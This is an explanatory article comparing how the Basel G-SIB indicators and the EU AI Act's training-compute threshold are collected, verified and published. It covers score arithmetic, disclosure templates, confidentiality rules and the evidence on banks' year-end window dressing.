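# Reporting, checking and publishing the figures that designate systemic banks and AI models

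## What is a designation indicator, and why does it matter who can see it?

Financial regulators place extra duties on banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and the European Union now does the same for AI models that could cause harm on a comparable scale. These duties follow from designation, which is an official decision or a legal presumption that a bank or model poses systemic risk. Designation is based on indicators, which are measured quantities such as a bank's total exposures or the amount of computation used to train a model.

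A bank's indicators come largely from accounts it already keeps, under accounting rules that its competitors also follow and that auditors know how to apply. But no accounting standard defines a training run, a user or a test score, so a regulator who wants bank-style reporting from AI developers must first define what the figures measure.

### Why regulators single out some banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of central banks, finance ministries and supervisors. Each November, the FSB publishes a list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulation, developed the method behind the list.

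The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the rulebook chapter on designation, explains why these banks are singled out. A bank that pursues its own profit has no reason to count the losses its collapse would cause others. If investors expect a government to rescue the bank, they lend to it too cheaply and watch it too little, which lets it take more risk. Taxpayers may then pay for the rescue. The Committee argues that the damage from a collapse crosses borders, so national rules alone cannot deal with it.

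The Committee measures how much harm a bank's failure would cause, not how likely it is to fail, so a cautious, well-run bank can still rank at the top of the list.

### How the score works

The Committee scores a sample made up of the world's 75 largest banks, the previous year's G-SIBs and any banks that national supervisors add. Each bank fills in a reporting template, a form with the same items and units for all banks. The score uses thirteen indicators from that form, grouped into five categories worth 20% each.

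For each indicator, the Committee adds up the values of all the banks in the sample. This sum is the denominator. The indicator score is the bank's share of it, in hundredths of a percentage point (basis points):

indicator score = (bank's value ÷ denominator) × 10,000

Each category score is the average of its indicator scores, and the overall score is the average of the five category scores, which the Committee rounds to a whole number. The table gives the weights and the end-2024 denominators used for the 2025 list. The denominators come from the Basel Committee's data page, *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*.

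| Category | Indicator | Weight in overall score | Denominator, end-2024 (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | 112,282 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Cross-jurisdictional claims | 10% | 26,525 |
| | Cross-jurisdictional liabilities | 10% | 21,778 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 6.67% | 11,305 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 6.67% | 11,117 |
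| | Securities outstanding | 6.67% | 20,204 |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 6.67% | 227,864 |
| | Payments | 6.67% | 3,448,906 |
| | Underwriting of debt and equity | 3.33% | 9,105 |
| | Trading volume | 3.33% | 242,670 (fixed income); 250,876 (equities and other) |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives, notional amount | 6.67% | 715,872 |
| | Level 3 assets | 6.67% | 756 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | 4,445 |

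A bank with exposures of €3,368 billion, for example, has 3% of the sample's total, so its size score is 300. A fifth of this, 60 points, counts towards its overall score. The only exception to the plain averaging is substitutability, meaning how hard it would be for customers to get the same service elsewhere, which the Committee capped at 500 points. It had found in 2013 that this category had more effect than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody.

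The denominators differ greatly in size. Level 3 assets are holdings that a bank must value with its own models because no market price is available. The whole sample holds only €756 billion of them, so an additional billion raises a bank's overall score by about 0.9 points, compared with about 0.02 points for an additional billion of total exposures. A bank that wants to lower its score needs to know these ratios, and it can work them out only if somebody publishes the denominators.

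The score is also relative. The denominator for total exposures grew by 69% between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, so the size score of a bank whose exposures stayed at €2,000 billion would have fallen from 302 to 178.

All this may change, because the Basel Committee (2026) opened a consultation on the methodology on 16 October 2026. The same day it issued final amendments against window dressing, the practice of lowering a reported figure around the measurement date and then letting it rise again.

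### The cut-off, the buckets and the 2026 list

A bank becomes a G-SIB at a score of 130, which means it accounts on average for 1.3% of the sample's activity. Scores above this cut-off fall into buckets of 100 points, each with an additional capital requirement. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* sets this requirement as a percentage of risk-weighted assets (the bank's assets, with riskier ones counting for more). The bank must meet it with common equity, essentially shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first. Supervisors may use their judgment to depart from the score, but the Committee expects them to do so rarely.

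| Bucket | Score | Additional capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

The FSB published the current list of 29 banks on 25 November 2026. The same banks were on the list a year earlier, but Gandel (2026) reported for Reuters that two had changed buckets. BNP Paribas went up from 1.5% to 2%, and the Japanese group MUFG went down from 1.5% to 1%. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank at 2.5%. Changes in the banks' own business explain most of the movement in scores, and complexity had the strongest effect, according to the FSB's account in Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026). BNP Paribas has until 1 January 2028 to meet its higher requirement. MUFG may use its lower one immediately, unless its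 national authority delays the reduction.

The effect of half a percentage point on a bank depends on the other rules that apply to it. BNP Paribas also has a separate European buffer for systemic institutions. That buffer reaches 2% on the same day in 2028, and only the higher of the two counts, according to Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026). The new bucket therefore doesn't increase the bank's risk-weighted buffer by itself. It does affect the bank's requirement for the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures without weighting them for risk. The bank expects that requirement to rise from 3.85% to 4.10% if its classification holds in 2027 and a related supervisory add-on stays the same. Its leverage ratio in September 2026 was 4.44%.

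Higher capital requirements are the most visible consequence of designation, but the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) also sets out requirements for debt that can absorb losses if a bank fails, plans to wind the group up in an orderly way, and stricter supervision of how the bank manages its risks and data.

### The AI counterpart: one threshold

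The EU's AI Act contains a much simpler test for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Under Article 51, such a model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers chose training compute as a stand-in for capability, reasoning that models trained with more computation tend to be able to do more.

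A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip that performs a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second would take about 317 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips at full speed would take under twelve days. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s refers to a chip's speed, not to this total.

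The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer whose model meets the condition to notify the Commission within two weeks, and allows the developer to argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models on its own initiative, using wider criteria that include user numbers and evaluation results (a model's performance on defined tests of capability or safety).

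The AI Act's threshold is an absolute amount of training compute, whereas a bank's score depends on the figures of all the other banks in the sample. If every developer doubled its training compute, more new models would cross the threshold and no existing model would fall below it. A developer can also tell from its own records where its model stands. Banks need each other's figures to calculate their scores, which is one of the strongest reasons for publishing bank indicators. That reason does not apply under the AI Act, so the case for publishing AI indicators has to rest on other grounds.

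### Collecting, verifying and publishing

Debates about transparency often treat collecting, verifying and publishing a figure as one act. Collection means that an authority receives the figure from a firm. Verification means checking the figure against evidence other than the firm's own statement. Publication means putting the figure where outsiders can read it.

Reporting, checking and publishing a figure can each happen without the others. When a developer announces in a blog post how many weekly users it has, it publishes a figure that may not have been collected by any authority or checked by anyone outside the company. Bank examiners collect and check a great deal of information about individual loans that the public never sees.

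Supervisors collect the figures because they cannot decide on a designation without them. For a single threshold, they may not need the exact value, only evidence that the model is above the threshold. A relative score requires far more data, because every bank in the sample must report every indicator, including banks that will never come near the cut-off.

Verification protects both the supervisor and competitors from false returns. The Basel Committee reviews the quality of the banks' data from June to August, and it notes that a correction by one bank changes every other bank's score through the denominator. The effect is usually small. If one bank understated its exposures by €1,000 billion, a rival's size score would rise from 300 to about 303 and its overall score by roughly half a point, which matters only to a bank at the very edge of a bucket. The Committee has likewise observed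 that differences between disclosed and final data have typically been too small to move a bank between buckets. Under the AI Act, a false figure does not change a competitor's status, but it lets the firm that submitted it avoid duties that its honest rivals must meet.

Publication gives the figures their widest audience, including banks, investors, researchers and the public. The Basel Committee discloses the cut-off, the denominators and each bank's indicators so that banks, regulators and market participants can see how a bank's actions might affect its score and its capital requirement. This matters to investors because a G-SIB that falls short of its buffer faces limits on dividends. Researchers can recalculate the scores and test whether the formula picks out the right banks. The public, which may have to pay for a rescue, can use the figures to check the regulator as well as the bank.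 If supervisors place a bank in a bucket that its score does not justify, people outside the process can ask why.

Competitors also read the published figures. This has been true for banks since the disclosures began, but a rival might learn more from an AI developer's training compute, which hints at how much the developer spent and how efficiently it trained. Such a figure may qualify as a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Publication also takes work. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must disclose all 13 indicators even if they play no part in the scoring, and a proposed threshold of €350 billion could spare 24 of them, according to Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*.

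An authority can also publish a designation and keep the indicator private. For banks, the FSB publishes the names and buckets, and the Basel Committee publishes the numbers behind them. For AI models, Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential business information. The article does not require anyone to publish the training compute of the listed models, so a reader could learn that a model is above the threshold without learning by how much.

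### What the accounts contribute

Bank reporting takes work even under common accounting rules. The instructions for the end-2025 exercise run to 59 pages. Most banks report as of 31 December, but Canadian banks use their October year-end and Japanese and Indian banks their March year-end. Some indicators, such as payments, measure flows over a year and do not appear on a balance sheet.

Still, much of the hard work of defining terms was done before the Committee wrote its first template. Accountants had settled which subsidiaries belong to a group and what counts as a Level 3 asset. The Committee could take its size indicator from the exposure measure that banks already calculate for the leverage ratio. The consolidated banking group is also the natural entity to report each figure, and the financial year is the natural reporting period.

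The AI Act attaches systemic risk to a model, not a company, and a model can be trained further after its release, so an AI regulator has to decide when one model ends and the next begins. The regulator also has to decide whether abandoned training runs count towards compute, whether a person with two accounts is one user or two, and which software and settings a model may use in a test. Otherwise, two developers could answer these questions differently in good faith and report figures that cannot be compared.

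## What do banks report, and what becomes public?

Banks could also disagree about definitions, so the Basel Committee issues detailed instructions every year. Its *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026) came out on 20 January 2026, about three weeks after the date that most banks' figures had to describe. The FSB published the resulting list ten months later.

Supervisors receive a bank's full return and keep it confidential. The bank publishes only thirteen totals from it. An outsider can use these and the denominators to recalculate the bank's score, but usually can't see the detail behind each figure.

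### What the workbook contains

The reporting template is an Excel workbook with a single data sheet, which each bank gets from its national supervisor. Banks must not alter the workbook or copy its cells into a new file. Yellow cells are mandatory. Green cells are for comments and for items that a bank may report on a best-efforts basis. The supervisor fills in the red cells. Every item has a permanent identifier, so the Committee can follow it from year to year even if its row moves.

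The workbook opens with general information, such as the accounting standard and the reporting unit. The bank must also give the date, language and exact web address of its public disclosure, and the page number if the figures are in a longer report. The rest of the workbook has three main parts.

| Part | What the bank enters | What it is for | Must the bank publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator items | The components of each of the 13 indicators | The totals determine the score | Only the totals, unless the national authority asks for more |
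| Ancillary indicators and items | Further measures, such as total and foreign net revenue | The indicators can support a supervisor's case for departing from the score | Not under the Basel standards |
| Memorandum items | More detail on the same subjects, on a best-efforts basis if necessary | Background data outside the score | Not under the Basel standards |

The definitions for the unscored parts take up about 13 pages of the instructions, compared with about 21 for the scored indicators. For end-2025 the Basel Committee removed thirteen unscored items, including payments in Brazilian reais, Norwegian kroner and Russian roubles. The oldest instructions on its website, for end-2012, have 29 pages. The length peaked at 65 pages for end-2022 and has since fallen to 59.

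A bank that lacks exact data may enter an estimate, but it must mark the cell "Estimated value" and briefly explain its method. It may enter zero only if it has none of the activity in question, and it must then select "Confirmed zero", which distinguishes a true zero from a missing figure. The workbook doesn't calculate a total until all of its components are present, so a bank can't leave one out.

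Some countries make parts of the exercise voluntary. If a bank there doesn't supply its data, its supervisor has to estimate the values from public information. Leaving the bank out would shrink the denominators and raise every other bank's score.

### How closely the Committee defines an item

The indicator for total exposures measures roughly everything that a bank has lent, invested or promised. Although the figure is familiar, it needs a detailed definition. The Committee devotes about five pages to it, even though it refers banks to the leverage ratio standard for many of the details.

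To calculate its total exposures, the bank adds up its derivatives, its securities financing transactions (mostly short-term loans backed by securities) and the other assets on its balance sheet. It then adds a percentage of its commitments that are not on the balance sheet, such as credit lines that customers haven't used. The percentage is 10%, 20%, 40%, 50% or 100%, depending on the type of commitment. The 10% rate applies to commitments that the bank can cancel at any time without notice, so €100 billion of such credit lines adds €10 billion to total exposures.

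Some countries include a bank's insurance subsidiaries in the group they supervise and others don't, so two identical groups could report different sizes. The Basel Committee therefore requires banks to include insurance subsidiaries in six of the thirteen indicators, among them total exposures and Level 3 assets. For the other seven, banks include whichever subsidiaries their supervisors already count under capital rules.

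Adding a subsidiary can count the same money twice, and the instructions give an example of how to avoid this. A bank has assets of €40, including a €3 investment in an insurance subsidiary and a €1 loan to it. The subsidiary has assets of €20, of which €3 are transactions with the bank. Simple addition would give €60. The bank instead counts only €17 of the subsidiary's assets, and then subtracts its own investment and loan:

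total exposures = 40 + 17 − 3 − 1 = €53

Other indicators depend on who the counterparty is. To report its assets and liabilities within the financial system, a bank has to know which of its customers are financial institutions. The Committee's definition of a financial institution includes hedge funds, pension funds and state-owned commercial banks, but excludes central banks and stock exchanges. The bank considers only its immediate counterparty. If it lends to a manufacturer that passes the money on to a hedge fund, the loan doesn't count.

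For payments, underwriting and trading volume, a bank reports its activity over the twelve months before its reporting date. If it merged with another firm during that year, it adds the two firms' activity together. Banks convert payments in foreign currencies at the year's average exchange rates, unless they collect daily figures and use daily rates. They then convert the total into euros at the Committee's published rate for 31 December.

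These definitions still leave some differences between countries. Banks should follow the Basel standard even if their national law departs from it. But if a bank's country hasn't finished adopting the 2017 definition of exposures and the bank can't use it, the bank may use the 2014 definition after consulting its supervisor. National supervisors may also let some banks use an older method for derivatives.

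### What stays confidential

Each bank sends its workbook to its national supervisor, which forwards the raw data to the Committee's secretariat. The secretariat treats the data as confidential and shares them, including the banks' names, with a small working group of supervisors. The Committee may circulate the thirteen indicator values more widely, since the banks publish those anyway.

Supervisors can use the confidential material when they believe a bank's score does not reflect its systemic importance. After the Committee calculates the scores, supervisors may propose adjustments, supported by the ancillary indicators or by qualitative information, such as information about a major restructuring. The Committee then makes recommendations to the FSB, which makes the final decision with the national authorities.

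In this process, a bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case for proposing a lower capital requirement than a higher one, while other authorities need a stronger case for proposing a higher one. The Basel Committee justifies this by saying that it sets minimum standards, but the rule also makes it harder for a home supervisor to favour its own bank or for a foreign supervisor to penalise a competitor of its banks.

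Supervisors must explain their judgment thoroughly and support it with verifiable arguments. But the disclosure rules cover only the indicators, so the public may never see those arguments.

### What banks publish

The public form, Template GSIB1, is much shorter. The Basel Committee's *Macroprudential supervisory measures* sets it out as a single table with one row for each indicator except trading volume, which has one row for bonds and other fixed-income instruments and another for equities and other securities. A bank must complete it if, in the previous year, its exposures exceeded €200 billion or it was a G-SIB, or if its supervisor added it to the sample.

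Banks have four months from the end of their financial year to disclose their figures, so most had until the end of April 2026. A bank that crosses the €200 billion threshold for the first time may take until July. Banks report in their own currency and can choose the layout. They must give the reference date and a link to the previous year's disclosure, and they may add comments, for example to explain an estimate or a merger.

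The figures a bank publishes must exactly match those it gives its supervisor. If it later changes a published figure, it must also send in a revised workbook. For the end-2025 exercise, the deadline for this was 31 July 2026. The confidential return contains more detail, but its totals are the same as the published ones.

A competitor can learn the size of a bank's derivatives business from GSIB1, for instance, but not which products or counterparties make it up. National authorities can require banks to publish the full breakdown, and banks can also publish it voluntarily. Either way, banks must use the workbook's format so that readers can compare the details as well as the totals.

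Outsiders start using the figures long before the official list appears. On 13 May 2026, *CCB stands apart as Chinese banks diverge on G-Sib indicators* (Walker, 2026) reported that all of China Construction Bank's indicators had risen in 2025, when its trading activity jumped. The FSB published its list more than six months later.

Collecting the figures is laborious, however. GSIB1 is one of the disclosures that banks make under Pillar 3, the part of the Basel rules on public information. Most banks publish these disclosures only as PDF files, which makes the data hard to combine and compare, according to A&O Shearman's *BCBS consultation on standard format for machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosures* (2025). The Basel Committee (2025) therefore proposed a standard machine-readable format in December 2025 and asked for comments by 5 March 2026. It would change the format of the disclosures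 without adding to their content.

The Committee uses the term "additional sample" for banks that must publish their figures but don't take part in the scoring. The 24 banks that the proposed €350 billion threshold could exempt make up 60% of this group, according to Walker, which implies that it now has about 40 members. The scoring would not be affected if those 24 stopped publishing, but outsiders would no longer see the figures of some banks that might later enter the main sample, as the Bank of Ningbo did between the end-2023 and end-2024 exercises.

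### What happens when a figure changes

Banks publish their indicators before supervisors have finished reviewing them, so the final data can differ from the published data. The Basel Committee says national authorities should require banks to disclose any difference. If a figure needs revision, the bank should publish the correct one in the financial quarter after the Committee finalises the scores.

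The instructions for GSIB1 are less strict. In the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a bank must restate its figures only if its national authority considers this necessary. The Committee's general rule thus depends on each national authority, and a small error may stay on a bank's website after the Committee has corrected it in its own calculations.

Corrections matter to other banks because of the denominator. Suppose that a bank reports €30 billion of Level 3 assets and then discovers that it left out another €50 billion. This is an unrealistically large error, but it makes the effect easy to see. The end-2024 denominator for Level 3 assets was €756 billion, so the correction raises it to €806 billion. Every other bank now has a smaller share of a larger total:

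change in every other bank's indicator score = 756 ÷ 806 − 1 = −6.2%

A rival with €37.8 billion of Level 3 assets would drop from 500 to 469 on this indicator. The indicator counts for one fifteenth of the overall score, so the rival would lose about two points overall. If its overall score had been 231, the drop to 229 would put it in a lower bucket and cut its additional capital requirement from 1.5% to 1%, even though its own business hadn't changed.

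The correction would have a far larger effect on the bank that made it. The bank's indicator score would rise from 397 to 993, adding about 40 points to its overall score. A supervisor checking whether a bank has understated its Level 3 assets should therefore look first at the effect on that bank's own score.

### When the denominators appear

The Basel Committee calculates the scores in August. In the previous year's exercise, the Committee approved the results on 2 October and then submitted them to the FSB (Basel Committee, 2025). When the FSB published its list on 27 November, the Committee released the denominators, the indicator values of every bank in the sample, the cut-off score and the bucket thresholds (Basel Committee, 2025). It also maintains an online dashboard with the scores of G-SIBs since 2014.

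Under paragraph 40.31 of the rulebook chapter on designation, the Committee publishes all this so that readers can work out how a bank's actions affect its score. Readers need the sample totals as well as the bank's own indicators. For example, dividing a bank's exposures of €3,368 billion by the sample's total of €112,282 billion gives a size score of 300 basis points.

For about seven months, however, readers have the banks' figures but not the matching official denominators. Anyone estimating that size score in May 2025 had only the end-2023 denominator, €104,258 billion, which gives 323, or 23 points too high. That error would have added nearly five points to the overall score. The error in the underwriting indicator would have been larger, because its denominator grew by 26% in a year, from €7,206 billion to €9,105 billion.

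An analyst can get a better estimate of banks' scores by adding up the banks' own disclosures, most of which are out by the end of July. This means finding each report, converting the currencies and accepting that some figures may still change. A machine-readable format would make this much easier and give banks near the edge of a bucket a better idea of their scores before the end of the year.

The exercise ends with a formal decision for each bank. Boursorama reported that the French supervisor notified BNP Paribas of its new bucket in November 2026, based on data for 31 December 2025. The higher buffer takes effect on 1 January 2028.

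### How the United States and the European Union apply the rules

The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force, so national and EU law determines what a bank must publish. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets the capital buffers for American banks on the list (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). It also has its own reporting form, the FR Y-15 or Systemic Risk Report, which covers the Basel indicators. Large bank holding companies file it every quarter, whereas the Basel exercise is annual.

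The Federal Reserve publishes most of the form bank by bank, including many of the components behind each total. The public can therefore see details that banks in other countries may give only to their supervisors. A bank can ask the Federal Reserve to withhold an item under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on public access to government records. One exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, and another protects material connected with bank supervision.

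Article 441 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires global systemically important institutions, the EU's term for G-SIBs, to publish their indicator values once a year. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank supervision rules, extend this to other banks with exposures above €200 billion. As under the Basel standards, banks can report the detailed components to supervisors without publishing them.

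EU law also has an exception for commercially sensitive information. Under Article 432 of the same regulation, a bank may leave out an item if publishing it would undermine the bank's competitive position, or if the bank owes a customer or counterparty confidentiality. The bank must state that it has omitted the item, give the reason and publish more general information on the subject. A European bank can decide to omit an item itself, whereas an American bank must persuade the Federal Reserve to keep it off the public form.

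## How far can the banks' figures be trusted?

A bank's published indicator can mislead because someone at the bank miscalculated it, or because it is correct for 31 December but gives a poor picture of the rest of the year. Supervisors look for miscalculations every summer. They were slower to deal with unrepresentative year-end figures, although ten of the thirteen indicators, with 87% of the weight in the score, describe the bank on a single day. The other three, payments, underwriting and trading volume, cover a whole year.

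### What the checks can catch

The workbook checks the entries as the bank fills them in. According to the Basel Committee's instructions, it flags empty cells, text where a number belongs, unconfirmed zeros and most negative values. It also compares some entries. For example, a bank reports the shares it holds in other financial institutions and, in a separate cell, the short positions that offset those holdings, which gain value when the share price falls. If the offset exceeds the holding, the workbook shows an error. Any such error blocks the indicator's total, just as a missing component does.

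These tests catch slips, but not plausible wrong answers. If a bank holds €80 billion of Level 3 assets but enters €30 billion, the workbook accepts the figure because it is a positive number in the right cell. Comparing the figure with the previous year's is more useful. The workbook has a column in which banks can explain large changes since the last exercise, and a bank that confused thousands with millions would stand out at once, unless it made the same mistake every year.

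The Committee also expects each bank to have an internal process for validating every item. The national supervisor must then ensure that the components of total exposures match the leverage ratio rules and the related disclosures. But the bank prepared both the exposure figures and the disclosures, probably from the same systems, so an error in those systems would appear in both and the comparison could miss it.

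Supervisors can submit corrections until about 1 August, towards the end of the Committee's data review. If a bank amends a figure after that, the Committee asks it to keep the old value publicly available, because the official score depends on it. Outsiders can therefore still reproduce the score exactly.

When a supervisor has to estimate a missing bank's figures from public information, some indicators are harder than others. It can estimate total exposures from the bank's balance sheet and leverage ratio, but for lending within the financial system it would need to know who the bank's customers are.

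### Audited accounts, unaudited indicators

External auditors examine a bank's annual accounts, but the Basel disclosure rules do not require them to give an opinion on the thirteen indicators. Instead, the bank must review the figures internally as carefully as it reviews the management commentary in its annual report, and a senior officer must attest in writing that the bank followed its own control procedures. National authorities can ask for more.

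Some indicators are much closer to the audited accounts than others. Level 3 assets are among the closest, because international accounting standards require companies to disclose them in the notes to their accounts. The figure for trading and available-for-sale securities also starts from accounting categories, but the bank then subtracts the securities that count as most liquid under banking rules. The accounts contain no line for the payments a bank made during the year. For cross-jurisdictional claims and liabilities, the Committee uses definitions consistent with the international banking statistics of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), so supervisors can compare banks' figures with those statistics.

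Even an audited figure can depend on judgment. An asset belongs in Level 3 if the market provides no data for an input that significantly affects its valuation, and somebody has to decide what counts as significant. If a bank moved €3.4 billion of assets from Level 3 to Level 2, the category for assets valued with observable market data, its overall score would fall by about three points. Banks used to report their Level 2 assets in the workbook too, which could help a supervisor notice such a move. The Committee dropped those items for end-2025, so supervisors now have to look for the change in the bank's accounts.

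A new accounting standard can also move assets out of an indicator. When banks adopted IFRS 9, the current international standard for financial instruments, some securities they had classed as available for sale moved to the amortised cost category. The Basel Committee's guidance excludes that category from the indicator for trading and available-for-sale securities. A bank's score could therefore fall even though the bank still owned the same securities.

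In the United States, a bank's chief financial officer signs the FR Y-15 and attests that it is correct to the best of their knowledge. The signature makes a named person responsible for the figures but doesn't verify them. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to change the American surcharge, describes the data on the form as often unavailable from other sources, which makes them difficult to verify.

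Supervisors can fine banks for poor reporting. In 2019 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup's British operations £43.9 million over failings in their capital and liquidity reporting, which had contained errors for years. The case did not concern G-SIB indicators.

### How ten days can change a bank's bucket

A bank could shrink for a few days in December to lower the figures measured at year-end. Audits and fines for misreporting would not deter this, because the figures would be accurate. An AI developer might similarly prepare a model for a test it knows is coming.

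Suppose a bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets expects a score of 232. If it scored 229 instead, it would drop from the second bucket to the first, and its common equity requirement would fall by €2.5 billion for at least a year.

A bank can lose three points by reducing the notional amount of its over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that banks agree directly with each other or with customers instead of trading on an exchange. The notional amount is the sum on which the parties calculate their payments. If two banks swap interest payments on €100 million, the notional amount is €100 million, even though neither bank hands over that sum.

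This indicator counts for one fifteenth of the overall score, so the bank has to reduce its indicator score by 45 points. At the end-2024 denominator of €715,872 billion, that requires a cut of:

(3 × 15 ÷ 10,000) × 715,872 = €3,221 billion

If the bank holds 4% of the sample's derivatives, it has about €28,600 billion of them, and the cut is 11% of that. Some of its contracts last only days or weeks, so it can let these expire in late December and write new ones in January.

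Rounding may make the task easier. An overall score of 232 can stand for anything from 231.5 to just under 232.5, and anything below 229.5 rounds to 229 or less. Depending on the exact score, a cut of between €2,150 billion and €3,220 billion is enough. This calculation treats the denominator as fixed, but the bank's own cut would shrink it slightly, so the bank would have to cut a little more.

The table shows how much a bank would have to cut from a single indicator to lose three points, again using the end-2024 denominators.

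| Indicator | Cut worth three points (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| Over-the-counter derivatives, notional amount | 3,221 |
| Total exposures | 168 |
| Cross-jurisdictional claims | 80 |
| Assets within the financial system | 51 |
| Trading and available-for-sale securities | 20 |
| Level 3 assets | 3.4 |

Level 3 assets need the smallest cut, but they are often hard to sell and buy back within two weeks. Short-term lending is easier to reverse, and one loan can affect several indicators. An overnight loan to a foreign bank counts towards total exposures, cross-jurisdictional claims and assets within the financial system. If the bank let €26 billion of these loans expire and used the money to repay its own debts, it would lose the three points without changing its derivatives.

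Because the score is relative, the gain also depends on what other banks do. If every bank in the sample cut its derivatives by 11%, no bank's score would change. If banks holding half of the sample's derivatives cut them by 11%, the indicator score of a bank that made no cut would rise from 400 to about 423, adding 1.6 points to its overall score.

### The evidence that banks do this

Researchers can look for window dressing by comparing banks' year-end figures with those for the rest of the year. A fall in December isn't proof, because customers may trade less over the holidays. In the better studies, researchers therefore check whether the fall is larger among banks that have more to gain from a lower score.

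In *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, a European Central Bank working paper, Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and Wedow (2019) found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end. The reductions were larger among banks with a stronger incentive to lower their indicators, and among those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust, which is hard to explain by the holidays alone. They also warned that markets may work less well when large banks withdraw some services at year-end.

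In *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, a BIS working paper on banks in the European Union, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) concluded that window dressing could reduce a bank's surcharge or help it avoid designation. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) of the Federal Reserve found that American banks' scores fell in the fourth quarter, mainly because the banks reduced the notional amount of their over-the-counter derivatives. Researchers can see this pattern because American banks file the FR Y-15 every quarter, whereas annual figures would not show changes within the year.

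The Basel Committee published its own working paper, by Naylor, Corrias and Welz, in March 2024. According to its title, the paper offers causal evidence from a quantitative impact study, in which supervisors collect extra data from banks to assess a rule. The Committee reported sizeable adjustments around the year-end, particularly in derivatives. Its research attributed around half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*.

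An estimate of one half leaves a large role for other causes, but half of a fall could still decide a bank's bucket. Suppose that derivatives at the bank with 232 points fall by €3,221 billion in December, and that half of this fall is seasonal. The seasonal half alone would take the bank to 230.5 points, which rounds up to 231 and keeps it in the second bucket. It would need the other half of the fall to reach the first bucket. But the estimate is an average across many banks, so a supervisor can't use it to accuse any particular bank.

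Three trade associations for large banks and derivatives dealers rejected the Committee's reasoning. They believed its concern with window dressing was "not founded on robust evidence", according to the International Swaps and Derivatives Association's (ISDA's) *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024). The associations said their comments aimed instead at better data over the whole financial year.

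Their objection matters much less for measuring how large and connected banks are than for punishing banks that manipulate their scores. A bank that is smaller on 31 December than during the rest of the year has an unrepresentative score, whether it planned the reduction or its customers did less business over the holidays. The studies agree on the direction of the effect, although they cover different groups of banks.

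### What averaging would change

The simplest remedy is to measure a bank more often and use the average. In the example, a bank cuts its derivatives by €3,221 billion for ten calendar days around the year-end. With a single measurement on 31 December, it loses three points. With a daily average, the cut affects only ten of 365 values:

3 × 10 ÷ 365 = 0.08 points

The benefit depends on how many measurements go into the average, as the next table shows.

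| Measurement | Effect of a ten-day cut at year-end | What the bank must do to lose three points |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 3 points | Make the cut once |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 0.75 points | Repeat it every quarter |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 0.25 points | Repeat it every month |
| Daily average | 0.08 points | Keep derivatives lower all year |

Even if the bank could remove all €28,600 billion of its derivatives for ten days, its score would fall by only about 0.7 points under a daily average. Quarter-end averages are a much weaker safeguard, because a bank could make the same ten-day cut around each of the four quarter-ends and carry on its normal business for the other 325 days of the year.

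In its 2024 consultation, the Basel Committee proposed that banks report averages over the year, preferably based on daily values, for indicators they now report as of a single date. At the time, it planned to start the change on 1 January 2027, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. It published the final amendments on 16 October 2026, less than three months before that date.

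For some indicators, the reporting template already collects the data needed to test the change. The end-2025 workbook has fields for the quarter-end, month-end and daily averages of a bank's cross-jurisdictional claims and liabilities, and for the twelve month-end values. A supervisor can therefore see whether a bank's claims dip every December and how much each type of average would change its score. Outsiders usually can't, because these figures are memorandum items.

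Daily averages of the same items are hard to produce. For an exact figure, a bank would have to classify its customers by country and remove transactions between its own subsidiaries every day, which it might now do only at the end of a month or quarter. The Basel Committee accepts an estimate if the bank has no daily data for the past twelve months. For Level 3 assets, a daily average contains little more information than a monthly one if the bank updates their values once a month.

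Averages are also harder to check. Auditors examine the balance sheet at the end of the financial year, so a year-end indicator can sometimes be traced to an audited number. A daily average includes 364 other values that no auditor has examined for the annual accounts. A supervisor could collect the year-end value alongside the average, compare the year-end value with the accounts, and then ask the bank to explain any large gap between the two.

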